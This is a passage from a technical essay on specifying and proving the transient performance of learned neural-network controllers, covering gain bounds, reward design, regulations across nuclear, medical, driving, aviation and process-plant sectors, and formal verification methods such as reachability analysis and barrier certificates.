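One way to cover disturbances that nobody has listed is a gain bound, which limits the plant's deviation in proportion to the size of the disturbance, whatever its shape or timing. Control theorists use two main kinds. Input-to-state stability concerns the largest disturbance so far, D. In its simplest form, for the vessel, it requires

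|T(t) − 300| ≤ C·e^(−λt)·|T(0) − 300| + g·D,

where C, λ and g are positive constants. The first term on the right allows for a bad start and dies away. The second is the lasting allowance. If D is extra heat in percent and g is 1 °C per percent, a disturbance of up to 15% may push the temperature 15 °C from the target, and one of 30% may push it 30 °C. It makes no difference whether the heat arrives as a step, a ramp or a series of pulses at an awkward spacing. The general definition allows any increasing function of D in place of g·D.

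The other kind is the L₂ gain, which compares the sizes of whole signals, where a signal's size is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. A system has an L₂ gain of at most γ if its output's size never exceeds γ times its input's size, plus an allowance for the starting state. Suppose γ is 2 °C per percent and the vessel receives 5% extra heat for 16 seconds, sampled once a second. The input's size is 5 × √16 = 20, so the temperature deviation's size may be up to 40. That permits a deviation of 10 °C for 16 seconds, 20 °C for four seconds or, if the vessel could heat up that fast, 40 °C for one second. An L₂ bound therefore cannot replace a limit on the peak temperature.

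Its advantage is that engineers can build it into a network. By the small-gain theorem, a feedback loop is stable if the plant's gain multiplied by the controller's gain is less than 1, because a disturbance then shrinks each time it goes round the loop. If the product is 0.5, the effects add up to at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 times the original disturbance. If it is 0.9, they add up to at most 10 times.

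In *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) designed a neural network whose gain stays below a chosen number for every setting of its trainable parameters. The network can therefore be trained on any objective without exceeding the bound. They calculated a gain of 18.573 for a simulated wheeled robot and limited the controller's gain to just under 1/18.573, or about 0.054. In simulation, four such robots reached their goals without hitting obstacles or one another, and the bound caused no noticeable loss of performance. The bound does not guarantee that the robots will avoid collisions, which the training objective only penalised.

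The robot in the published equations has no finite L₂ gain. Each movement adds to its position, so a brief command displaces it permanently, and that displacement makes the output's L₂ norm grow without limit. The gain could be finite only if another controller pulled the robot back, and the equations include none.

Finding the plant's gain is often the hard part. As Zakwan and colleagues explain, experiments usually give only a lower bound, because some untried input may produce a larger response. If the largest gain seen in tests is 10, engineers might limit the controller's gain to 0.09. But if the plant's true gain is 12, the product of the two gains is 1.08 and the theorem no longer applies.

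### What a gain bound costs

A small gain makes for a weak controller. Suppose each extra percent of cooling lowers the vessel's final temperature by 4 °C. The controller's gain must then be below 0.25% of cooling per degree, say 0.2. If a lasting disturbance would raise the temperature by 20 °C without control, the deviation e settles where

e = 20 − 4 × 0.2 × e,

which gives 11.1 °C. The loop is provably stable, but the vessel sits at 311 °C and never meets its settling requirement. A PID loop would bring it back to 300 °C, because its integral term keeps adding cooling for as long as any error remains. For the same reason, the integral term has no finite gain, and the theorem rules it out.

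Two other designs avoid this drawback by assuming more about the plant. *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the integral term and replaces the fixed multipliers of a conventional loop with neural networks, built so that a larger error always produces a stronger correction. The loop is then stable and settles exactly at its target, provided that the plant is passive, which roughly means that it cannot release more energy than it has received. Many power and transport networks qualify. In simulations of vehicle platoons and power grids, the design cut the transient cost by at least 30% compared with the best linear controllers, while neural networks without this structure became unstable. The proof guarantees that the plant eventually reaches its target, but it does not limit how long this takes or how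 far the output overshoots.

Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, start from a conventional controller that already stabilises the plant. They add a program that predicts each measurement and a network that corrects the controller's command. The network receives only the difference between the measurement and the prediction. If the program predicts 301 °C and the thermometer reads 304 °C, the network receives 3 °C. With a perfect model of the plant, the program predicts the effect of the network's corrections, so they don't change this difference. The plant then stays stable with any stable network, whatever its gain. If the model is wrong, the corrections do change the difference, and the network needs a gain limit.

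Besides finding small-gain bounds too cautious, Barbara and colleagues object that a gain bound around a single operating point is too weak for a learned controller, which must also work in conditions missing from its training data. A bound on deviations from 300 °C is of little use when an operator sets the vessel to 280 °C. They prefer contraction, a property under which any two runs with the same inputs converge:

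|difference after t steps| ≤ β·αᵗ·|difference at the start|, with α < 1.

If β is 1.5 and α is 0.95 per second, two runs that start 10 °C apart are within 0.7 °C of each other after a minute, wherever they started. But the design can provably lose this property when the plant is nonlinear, the sensors measure only part of its state and unknown disturbances act on it, as in most real transients. The design then guarantees only that the response to unknown disturbances stays bounded.

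Engineers can choose how much performance to give up for robustness. *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (2023) demonstrates this adjustable trade-off in simulations of a magnetic suspension and a pendulum.

The plant has physical limits whatever gain is chosen. Once the vessel's cooling valve is fully open, cooling cannot increase to match any extra heat, and the temperature rises out of proportion to the disturbance. A gain bound must therefore come with a maximum disturbance size, though not a list of disturbance shapes. Some faults also change the plant instead of adding a disturbance to it. A fouled pipe, for example, changes the gain used in the calculation.

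### Why a training reward is not a specification

Engineers usually express what they want from a learned controller as a reward, but a controller can earn a high reward without meeting the requirement. In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) trained networks to control a simulated pendulum that falls over unless something holds it up. The reward penalised only control effort, so the unconstrained networks earned nearly the highest possible reward by doing nothing and letting the pendulum fall.

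They expected this result, because nothing in the reward favoured any other behaviour. Their method treats stability as a hard constraint and the reward as a softer goal. After each training step, a program searches for a proof that the loop is stable. If it finds none, it moves the network's parameters to nearby values for which a proof exists. The network trained this way kept the pendulum up with a tenth of the cost of a linear controller under the same constraint. It took longer to bring the pendulum upright, because neither the reward nor the constraint included speed. The method can enforce an L₂ gain bound in the same way, but doubling the size of both plant and network can multiply the computation by 64.

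A more careful reward would have penalised falling, but training would still have optimised only the average. Suppose one controller has a robustness value of +1 in each of ten disturbances, while another has +5 in nine and −4 in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 4.1 against 1, but only the first meets the requirement every time.

Meng and Fan reduce this problem by training directly on the robustness value, capped at 0.5. The first controller then averages 0.5 and the second only 0.05. They do not claim that the trained network always meets its requirement, because training may be imperfect and the robot may encounter conditions it was not trained for. They also add a separate reward for performance, such as reaching a goal quickly, and this reward can outweigh a small violation.

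Training on a formula also means training on an approximation of it. The lowest of many scores changes abruptly when a different moment becomes the worst, so programs replace it with a smooth formula whose sharpness depends on a number k. If all 120 samples of a response have a margin of 1, the smooth version gives 1 − ln(120)/k. This is 0.99 with the k of 500 that Meng and Fan use, but −1.4 with a k of 2, which falsely indicates a violation. For these reasons, engineers should score the finished controller on the exact formula, one disturbance at a time, even if they trained it on something similar.

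### Who can set the numbers

No single group knows enough to fill in the vessel's requirement. Chemists know how long the contents can withstand 315 °C, metallurgists know how many temperature swings the walls will survive, and operators have the records of past disturbances. The team that trains the controller knows what the controller can achieve and can therefore spot impossible demands, but it is a poor choice for setting the limits because it would be under pressure to write down whatever the network already does.

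Somebody must also check that the plant can physically meet the requirement. If the largest step in the envelope heats the vessel by 0.8 °C per second and extra cooling takes 10 seconds to act, the temperature will rise by 8 °C whatever the controller does, which leaves a margin below the 320 °C limit. If the cooling took 30 seconds, the temperature would rise by 24 °C and no controller could comply. The owner would then need a faster valve, a smaller envelope or a higher limit.

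The damage target, which allows one demand on the vessel's shutdown every ten years, can determine the edge of the envelope. If steps above 10% occur every year but steps above 15% only once in ten years, the controller has to handle every step up to 15%, assuming heat steps are the only cause of trips.

An envelope based on operating records is least reliable for rare events. If a plant has had one step above 15% in ten years, its owner can conclude with 95% confidence only that such steps occur no more than about once every two years on average. The owner could pool records from similar plants or extend the envelope to be safe, but a larger envelope would require a stronger cooling system or a more cautious controller. Timing is even harder to get from records. Airbus's designers could have studied years of flight data without seeing two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

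## What do regulators and standards ask for?

Regulators and standards bodies set part of a performance requirement before the plant's owner writes it. A rule can limit a learned controller from outside, for instance by requiring a trip or a backup controller. It can also specify how the controlled plant must respond to a disturbance, as the grid's ride-through standard does. Most current rules predate the recent interest in learned controllers and apply to controllers of any design.

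### Nuclear power

US law mostly regulates a reactor controller's behavior in transients indirectly, through requirements on the plant as a whole. The General Design Criteria, in Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, cover "anticipated operational occurrences", which are disturbances that a plant should expect at least once in its lifetime, such as a turbine trip or the loss of outside power. Criterion 10 requires the fuel to stay within its design limits during all of them. It applies to the cooling, control and protection systems together, so a plant whose controller handles a turbine trip badly can still comply if the protection system acts in time. Criterion 13 requires controls that keep the important variables within prescribed ranges, but doesn't set a peak deviation or a settling time.

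The Canadian, British and US regulators set out how they think about AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Their disclaimer makes clear that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. It sorts uses of AI into four regions, according to how far the AI acts without people and how much its failure could affect safety or security:

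| | People act on the AI's output | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region one | Region two |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region three, such as a tool that helps design safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

Regions three and four differ in how much time people have to check the AI's output. An engineer can check a proposed design before anyone builds it, but an operator may not be able to check a control action before it takes effect. In region four, the regulators therefore want either an AI that works properly or more robust equipment to contain the AI's failures.

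The three regulators treat it as a key safety principle that nobody should place undue demand on a protection system. In their example, an AI program analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often for no good reason, and each turbine trip leads to a reactor trip, so the protection system has to act more often than it should. This demand-rate argument counts against placing a learned controller in region two on the grounds that a trip protects the reactor whatever the controller does. The regulators don't quantify "undue".

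The regulators expect confidence in an AI component to come from the architecture around it, because no method exists to quantify the component's failure probability. For example, conventional equipment could restrict the AI's inputs and outputs so that every output it can produce is safe. This works only if a fixed range of outputs is always safe. The invented vessel has no such range, because a cooling valve that is 30% open may be right at 300 °C in normal operation but far too little when the pump falters. The limiter would have to change the permitted range with the temperature and its rate of rise, which would make it more complicated and harder to verify. The regulators also doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance for most AI systems, because the systems have too many internal states.

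British work since then has come closer to asking for a specified response. The safety consultancy Adelard wrote two reports for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). One of them, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), identifies a general lack of specified behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using AI in nuclear plants. If nobody has written down what the AI should do, engineers struggle to analyse what could go wrong, and testing can achieve only a limited amount.

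The second report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), orders deployment mainly by how well other equipment can contain the AI. Systems with almost no effect on safety come first, then those that conventional limits and monitors can contain, then those that are hard to monitor but have a safe state, and finally safety-critical ones. Adelard recommends starting with AI that has at most "limited control". It also rates a failure as riskier if monitors cannot detect it, for example when an output is plausible but wrong. A learned controller that responds too gently to a fast transient could go undetected because each of its commands would look normal.

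Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of its risk rating because the likelihood that an AI will fail on out-of-distribution inputs may be very hard to estimate and can change with retraining. This omission is sensible, but the demand-rate argument needs a figure for that frequency. Adelard warns that even an AI with no safety function can stress other plant systems and operators if it fails often. It thinks the nuclear industry is early in the first of three phases, and expects critical AI systems to be justifiable only in the third, three to ten years away.

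In ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), nuclear companies and regulators worked through mock safety arguments for using AI to read X-ray images of welds and to sort nuclear waste. They found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, though ONR does not treat the report as a formal position. The finding applies only partly to control, because both systems classify data and neither operates a plant, but the structure of the argument still applies. Its first claim was that the system's requirements are sufficiently defined, and the others were that the system meets them at the start and will go on meeting them. British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the method to the operator, who must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The operator of a learned controller would therefore have to propose a performance requirement, or explain why a trip makes one unnecessary.

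The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides for their fit with AI, and concluded in October 2024 that the existing framework is generally sufficient, though some areas may need clarification. Matt Dennis, one of the joint paper's main authors, said the same in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), but thought verifying an AI's explainability was less straightforward. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the gaps in the guides include testing before operation and periodic testing afterwards, both of which a learned controller would need.

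The NRC's later work mostly concerns programs that monitor equipment. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) presents an exercise with two national laboratories to prepare and evaluate a mock submission for an AI safety application. According to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, the exercise's subject is condition monitoring, which looks for signs that a component is wearing out. Slides from NRC (2026) propose matching the scrutiny of such programs to the importance of the equipment, the program's task, the consequences of its failure and the maturity of the technology. An owner could grade a learned controller in a similar way, but the grade would determine only how closely the NRC examines the controller, not what response the NRC should look for.

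The NRC's AI Strategic Plan of September 2025 does not fill the gap either, because it covers the agency's own use of AI (Flanders, *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*). Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* complains that the NRC, unlike regulators in other nuclear powers, has no regulations specifically for AI. The NRC does lack such regulations, but the comparison is less fair, at least for Britain, which also relies on its general rules. International work has a similar focus on monitoring. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a project in which experts built a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time.

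### Medicine

Medical rules have long included measures of transient response. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10, published in 2007 and last amended in 2020, covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, which measure something about a patient, such as blood pressure, and adjust the treatment to keep it near a target. The standard defines response time, settling time, overshoot, steady-state deviation and tracking error, which manufacturers use to describe how their device behaves. It also provides for a fallback mode, which the device enters when it can no longer control the treatment properly. For an infusion pump, this might be a fixed rate that a doctor chose beforehand.

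The standard does not set numerical values. A single overshoot limit for all devices would make little sense, because an overshoot that is harmless in one treatment could be dangerous in another. But this also leaves the manufacturer to set the disturbance envelope.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, its final guidance of September 2023. The FDA recommends that manufacturers examine how the device handles disturbances and differences between patients, and plan when it enters and leaves its fallback modes. Manufacturers may use computer models of patients for some of this work if they can show the models are credible. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it will probably have to justify another approach.

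Medicine thus combines a specified response with an external limit. The weak point for a learned controller is the choice of patients. If a company trains an insulin controller on 100 simulated patients and tests it on the same 100, it can report excellent settling times and still know little about how the controller would perform for a patient who responds twice as strongly to insulin. The response measures would not reveal this problem, so the envelope has to state the range of patients as well as the size of a meal.

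### Driving

The clearest numbers are in UN Regulation 157, which has been in force since 2021. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway until it asks the driver to take over. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too closely. For cut-ins, the regulation draws the edge of the envelope with a formula. The car must avoid a collision if

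TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the speed at which the car is closing in on the other vehicle, in metres per second. TTC, the time to collision, is the gap between them divided by v. The clock starts when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that.

The formula describes a car that takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower. The car closes the gap by 3.5 metres before braking begins and by another 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres while it slows, so it needs a gap of 11.8 metres, or a TTC of 1.18 seconds. A collision would break the rule if the other vehicle cut in 15 metres ahead, but not if it cut in 8 metres ahead.

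Outside the stated conditions, such as at 8 metres, the regulation accepts that the car may not be able to avoid every collision, but forbids it to switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy. This is one of the few rules in any sector on how a controller must behave beyond its envelope. A learned controller that brakes well at 12 metres but freezes at 8 would violate it, even though the regulation does not mention training data.

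The rules also require the car to bring itself to a controlled stop if the driver does not respond to a takeover request. Except in a severe failure, it may not begin to do so until at least ten seconds after the request. The learned controller is usually still driving during that time, so how well it handles the situation still matters after the request.

Disturbances on a motorway are fairly easy to list, but similar formulas for a city would have to cover far more situations. The UN's newer rules on automated driving therefore rely less on formulas. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it that June. The draft requires a manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Auditors examine the company's safety management,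 testers try the vehicle on tracks and roads, and the manufacturer reports how the vehicle performs in service.

The draft covers situations that nobody listed, such as the failure of every traffic light in a city. It is also harder to test than the cut-in formula, because two engineers who can agree on whether a car met the formula may well disagree about what a careful driver would have done at the fortieth dark junction in a row.

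### Aviation

Airworthiness law directly specifies how an aircraft must respond. For example, section 25.181 of the US rules for large aeroplanes requires that short-period oscillations, the quick nodding of the nose after a disturbance, be "heavily damped". A learned flight controller that left the aircraft nodding for a minute would fail, even if it never approached a dangerous angle. The section states the range of speeds it covers, but "heavily" is open to some interpretation.

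ASTM International's standard F3269, last revised in 2021, describes run-time assurance for aircraft, which relies on a monitor and a backup controller outside the learned controller. The standard calls the backup the recovery function. Engineers have to assure the monitor and the recovery function, but not the learned controller, to a level that matches the hazard. F3269 is voluntary, so it matters in certification only where an authority accepts it as a way of meeting the law.

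The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would also examine how the network is developed. In its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the learned component has to work. The finished system should include what amounts to a novelty monitor, which checks that inputs stay within that domain in both range and distribution and alerts users when they do not. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026.

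These proposals would be more useful for a pilot's assistant than for a learned autopilot, because they deal with AI that helps people or works alongside them and leave reinforcement learning, one of the two main ways to train a controller, for later. The industry's own process standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European partner EUROCAE, is similarly limited, concentrating on components trained by supervised learning before the aircraft enters service. It might therefore cover a controller made by behaviour cloning. The standard was still unpublished at the end of 2025.

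### General safety standards

Chemical plants and many factories rely on IEC 61508, which also underlies safety standards for several other industries. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. Owners therefore usually keep a learned controller outside the safety system and use a conventional trip for protection.

The standard limits the reliability an owner may claim for such a controller. If the controller's failures place demands on the trip and the owner has not developed it as a safety system, the owner may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure every 11 years. The invented vessel's damage target allows one demand every ten years, which is just within the limit. If the vessel's shutdown failed once in 500 demands instead of once in 1,000, the target would allow only one demand every 20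 years. The owner could not claim that rate for a controller not developed as a safety system, however well it had performed, and would have to improve the shutdown or develop the controller to safety standards.

Developing a neural network to those standards requires a failure probability, and Bensalem and colleagues show how one could in principle be defined. Add up the probabilities of all the inputs for which the network gives the wrong answer:

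probability of failure on demand = Σ O(x) × w(x),

where O(x) is the probability of meeting input x in operation, and w(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The formula is simple, but the answer depends heavily on O. Suppose the vessel's network fails in 0.1% of pump faults and in 10% of faults that arrive while a pipe is fouled. If fouling is present in 2% of faults, the network fails in about 0.3% of them overall. If fouling is present in 10%, it fails in about 1.1%, though nobody has changed the network. For transients that nobody foresaw, O is unknown. There may also be no single right answer to compare with, because many sequences of valve positions can bring a temperature back to 300 °C.

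A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC has been adapting functional safety to AI. Its technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) classifies AI by how far existing safety methods can be applied to the technology and by the AI's role in safety. One role covers AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly. The vessel's controller has this role because its mistakes determine how often the trip has to act. The report contains no requirements. The committee intends to set them in a three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still a draft at the end of 2025.

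Bensalem and colleagues observed in 2023 that standards for learned components offer high-level principles and leave concrete methods to interpretation. That is still broadly true of the documents meant for every industry. Those for lane keeping and the grid set requirements in seconds and metres, which was possible because each committee dealt with only one kind of plant.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their surroundings. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, so they can meet much of the requirement with measures outside the learned controller. The article gives no figures for resilience or redundancy,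 and harmonised standards are supposed to add the detail.

None of this is binding yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates for the high-risk duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists itself, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Cars and aircraft are mostly outside Article 15 because the Act leaves them to their own legislation.

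It is doubtful whether the Act covers a learned controller in a power plant. Its recitals describe the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A program that trips a turbine fits this description, but one that runs the turbine arguably does not, because the plant cannot function without it. Its failure could be just as dangerous, however, and the Act's general definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so lawyers could argue that the controller is covered.

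### The sectors compared

The table gives the position as of October 2026.

| Sector | Limit from outside | Specified response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, US | Protection system keeps the fuel within its limits | Variables stay within prescribed ranges; no recovery times | In force; no rules specific to AI control |
| Nuclear, UK | Operator proposes it and ONR judges it | Operator proposes it and ONR judges it | In force; AI reports are advisory |
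| Medicine | Fallback mode | Settling time, overshoot and other measures; manufacturer chooses the values | Standard in use; FDA guidance final but not binding |
| Driving | Request to the driver, then a controlled stop | Cut-in and braking criteria for lane keeping | Regulation 157 in force; wider UN rules sent for a vote in June 2026 |
| Aviation | Monitor and recovery function (ASTM F3269) | Damping of the aircraft's oscillations | Airworthiness law in force; F3269 voluntary; EASA's AI specifications proposed |
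| Chemical and other process plants | Independent trip; limit on the credit a controller can earn | None in IEC 61508 | In use; AI specification in preparation |
| Grid: solar, wind and batteries | Trips permitted only outside the ride-through zone or under listed exceptions | Time limits for staying connected and restoring output | FERC approved the standard in July 2025 |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Backup or fail-safe plans are optional | General duty of resilience, without figures | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

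The rules that specify a response define disturbances by what happens to the plant, regardless of what the training data contained. A cut-in at 12 metres is therefore inside Regulation 157's envelope even if the network was never trained on one, and the manufacturer cannot use unfamiliarity as an excuse. If a transient is outside both the envelope and the training data, Regulation 157 still forbids the car to stop responding, and the UN draft would hold it to the standard of a careful driver. EASA's proposals would require the system to detect that its inputs are unfamiliar, but would not require any particular recovery.

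The gap is wider in nuclear power and process plants, where no rule limits peak deviation or recovery time for a learned controller in any transient, familiar or not. The owner therefore decides what to require beyond the trip. In medicine, the right measures exist, but the manufacturer sets the envelope and may limit it to patients the controller already handles well.

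## Can it be proved in advance that the controller will comply?

A performance requirement covers infinitely many cases, such as a 9% rise in heat input when the vessel is at 301.7 °C, or a 9.1% rise at 301.8 °C. Tests can try only some of these cases, but a mathematical proof can cover every case in the disturbance envelope if engineers have equations for the plant.

The proof has to treat the network and the plant as one system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes verifying a trained network by itself from verifying a feedback loop, where the specification concerns the states of the plant. Verifying only the network can miss unsafe behavior. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives the example of networks for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Several papers had verified properties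 of these networks, but later work found flights in which the networks' advice led to near mid-air collisions.

### Enclosing every possible run

Reachability analysis computes, for each moment, a set that contains every state the plant could be in:

1. Enclose all the starting states in a set, such as every temperature from 295 to 305 °C.
2. Bound the network's output for all states in the set. A verification program usually works through the network layer by layer. If a neuron outputs 2x − 1, or zero when that is negative, and x lies between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 0 and 1.
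3. Advance the plant model by one step for every combination of state, command and disturbance, and enclose the results in a new set.
4. Check the new set against the requirement. If it contains no forbidden state, no run can violate the requirement at that step.
5. Repeat from the new set until the end of the period.

An enclosure may be larger than necessary but never smaller, so a pass proves that the controller complies. A failure may mean only that the enclosures were too loose.

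For a small worked case, let x be the vessel's deviation from 300 °C in units of 5 °C, measured every ten seconds. Suppose the deviation ten seconds later is

x' = 0.9x + u + w,

where u is the effect of the network's cooling command and w is a disturbance. A verification program has shown that u is always within 0.1 of −0.3x, but only for x between −2 and 2, which is 290 to 310 °C. Within that range, x' = 0.6x + e + w, where e is at most 0.1 in size.

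If w is at most 0.5 in size, then

|x'| ≤ 0.6|x| + 0.6.

A run that starts with x between −1 and 1 stays within 1.2 after one step, 1.32 after two and 1.39 after three. The bound creeps towards 1.5 and never passes it, because 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.6 = 1.5. The temperature therefore stays between 292.5 and 307.5 °C at every reading, for as long as the assumptions hold. (Practical tools also enclose the motion between readings.)

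The same equations show that the controller fails the settling requirement, under which the temperature must return to within 3 °C of 300 °C. If w stays at 0.5, x settles no lower than (0.5 − 0.1)/0.4 = 1, so the temperature settles at 305 °C or above.

If w can be as large as 1.0, the bound becomes 0.6|x| + 1.1, which gives 1.7 after one step and 2.12 after two. The temperature could then reach 310.6 °C, where nobody has verified the network's output, so the proof no longer applies. If the network kept following −0.3x as closely as before, x would never exceed 2.75, or 313.75 °C, which is well below the 320 °C limit.

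Engineers can use the verification program to check whether the network does so up to x = 2.75. The program needs no training data, so it can bound the output at 313 °C just as it does at 303 °C. Proof can thus cover one kind of out-of-distribution input, a reading outside the trained range. If the check fails, engineers can retrain the network or shrink the envelope. With the original range, the proof holds for disturbances of up to 0.7, because 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 2.

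### Keeping the state and the command together

The calculation worked because it treated the command as a function of x. A cruder program would record only that x is between −1.5 and 1.5 and that u is between −0.55 and 0.55, and then combine the worst of each:

0.9 × 1.5 + 0.55 + 0.5 = 2.4.

This pairs a hot vessel with a command that heats it further, though the network has been shown to cool at x = 1.5. The bound becomes 1.2|x| + 0.6, which grows at every step, so the program cannot prove that the loop is stable, even though it is. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) describes this dependency problem with a simpler case. Any number minus itself is zero, but a program given only that the number is between 1 and 2 computes a range from −1 to 1 for the difference.

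One remedy is to split the states into small cells. If the program divides the range from −2 to 2 into eight cells and treats x and u as independent only within each cell, the next state is at most 1.95, so the vessel stays in the verified range. But each added variable multiplies the number of cells, and eight cells for each of 12 variables would make about 69 billion. The other remedy is to keep a formula that links the command to the state, as the first calculation did. Most current tools combine the two.

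*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses cells to analyze the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The plant has two variables, position and speed, and the analysis needed 341,523 cells. The network had five hidden layers of 30 neurons each. One verification program bounded the network's choices in all the cells in 73 seconds, while another took 16 hours. Testing 100 random points in each cell missed one possible command in one cell.

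They proved that the car reaches the top from any starting state, even with a disturbance of up to a quarter of the engine's force. The model they used to plan the controller included disturbances twice as large, so the proof covers only part of the disturbance range the controller was designed for.

### Certificates

Engineers can avoid stepping through time if they find a barrier certificate, which is a function B of the plant's state that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every forbidden state. B must also never go from zero or below to above zero in any step that the network, the plant and the permitted disturbances can produce. No run can then reach a forbidden state. For the vessel with w up to 0.5, B = |x| − 1.5 works.

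A Lyapunov function V shows that the plant recovers. It must fall at every step until the plant is in a stated region around its target. For the vessel, V = |x| falls whenever |x| is above 1.5, and the calculation gives a rate:

|x'| − 1.5 ≤ 0.6 × (|x| − 1.5).

The excess over 1.5 shrinks by at least 40% at each step. Starting from 310 °C, where the excess is 0.5, the vessel is within 0.04 of the region after five steps, or 50 seconds. The barrier thus limits the peak deviation, and the Lyapunov function limits the recovery time. These are the two main parts of a performance requirement.

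For a plant with many variables, engineers first have to find such a function. A common method is to train a second neural network as a candidate, use a solver to find a state where the candidate breaks one of the conditions, add that state to the training data and try again. If no candidate meets the conditions, engineers can't tell whether the controller is unsafe or the right function is just hard to find. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) looks instead for an inductive invariant, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside, and describes barrier certificates as a related technique for plants modelled in continuous time.

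### Proofs without a time limit

The vessel's bound stopped growing, so its proof holds indefinitely. In harder problems the enclosures usually keep growing, and reachability tools can cover only seconds of operation. Teuber and colleagues object that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip.

One approach splits the problem in two using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about systems that combine a computer's separate decisions with continuous motion. In the first half, which doesn't involve the network, engineers write a rule that defines which commands are acceptable in each state, and prove that any controller obeying it keeps the plant safe for all time. For a car following another that moves at constant speed, full braking is always acceptable, and gentler commands are acceptable only if the gap is large enough. The proof uses the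 region from which full braking can still prevent a crash, which is much like a backup controller's recoverable region. For example, a car closing at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs a gap of 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, plus an allowance for the time between decisions.

In the second half, a program checks that the network obeys the rule in every state in the region. Obeying the rule keeps the car inside the region, so a network that passes this check keeps the car safe on a trip of any length. The rule contains squared terms, such as the squared speed in the braking distance, but fast verification programs handle only straight-line limits. Teuber and colleagues' program, N³V, therefore encloses each curve with straight lines and then checks every apparent violation against the exact formula.

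They trained two cruise-control networks, with two and four layers of 64 neurons, and each analysis took 1 to 2.5 minutes. The larger network chose unsafe commands for about 3% of inputs, and some of these led to crashes. Because the program lists every unsafe region, they could train the network further on those states. After two rounds, the only unsafe states left had gaps of less than a thousandth of the largest gap analysed, and an emergency-braking backup could handle those.

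Four reachability tools were tested on the same problem with 0.009% of the states. One took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three proved nothing. N³V took 70 seconds to prove safety for all the states over unlimited time. The comparison somewhat favors N³V, which starts from a rule that people have already proved safe, while the other tools were built for short periods.

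A harder test used existing networks for vertical ACAS X advice, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The proof succeeded for two of the eight previous advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. For the other six, the program ran for three to four and a half hours and found between 5,000 and 50,000 regions with unsafe advice. In one case the network issued an advisory to descend to a climbing aircraft, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The two successful proofs apply only if the other aircraft flies level, and they don't cover the advisory that the way is clear. A suitable rule was already available for ACAS X, but a reactor's owner would need somebody to devise and prove one.

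### What current tools can prove

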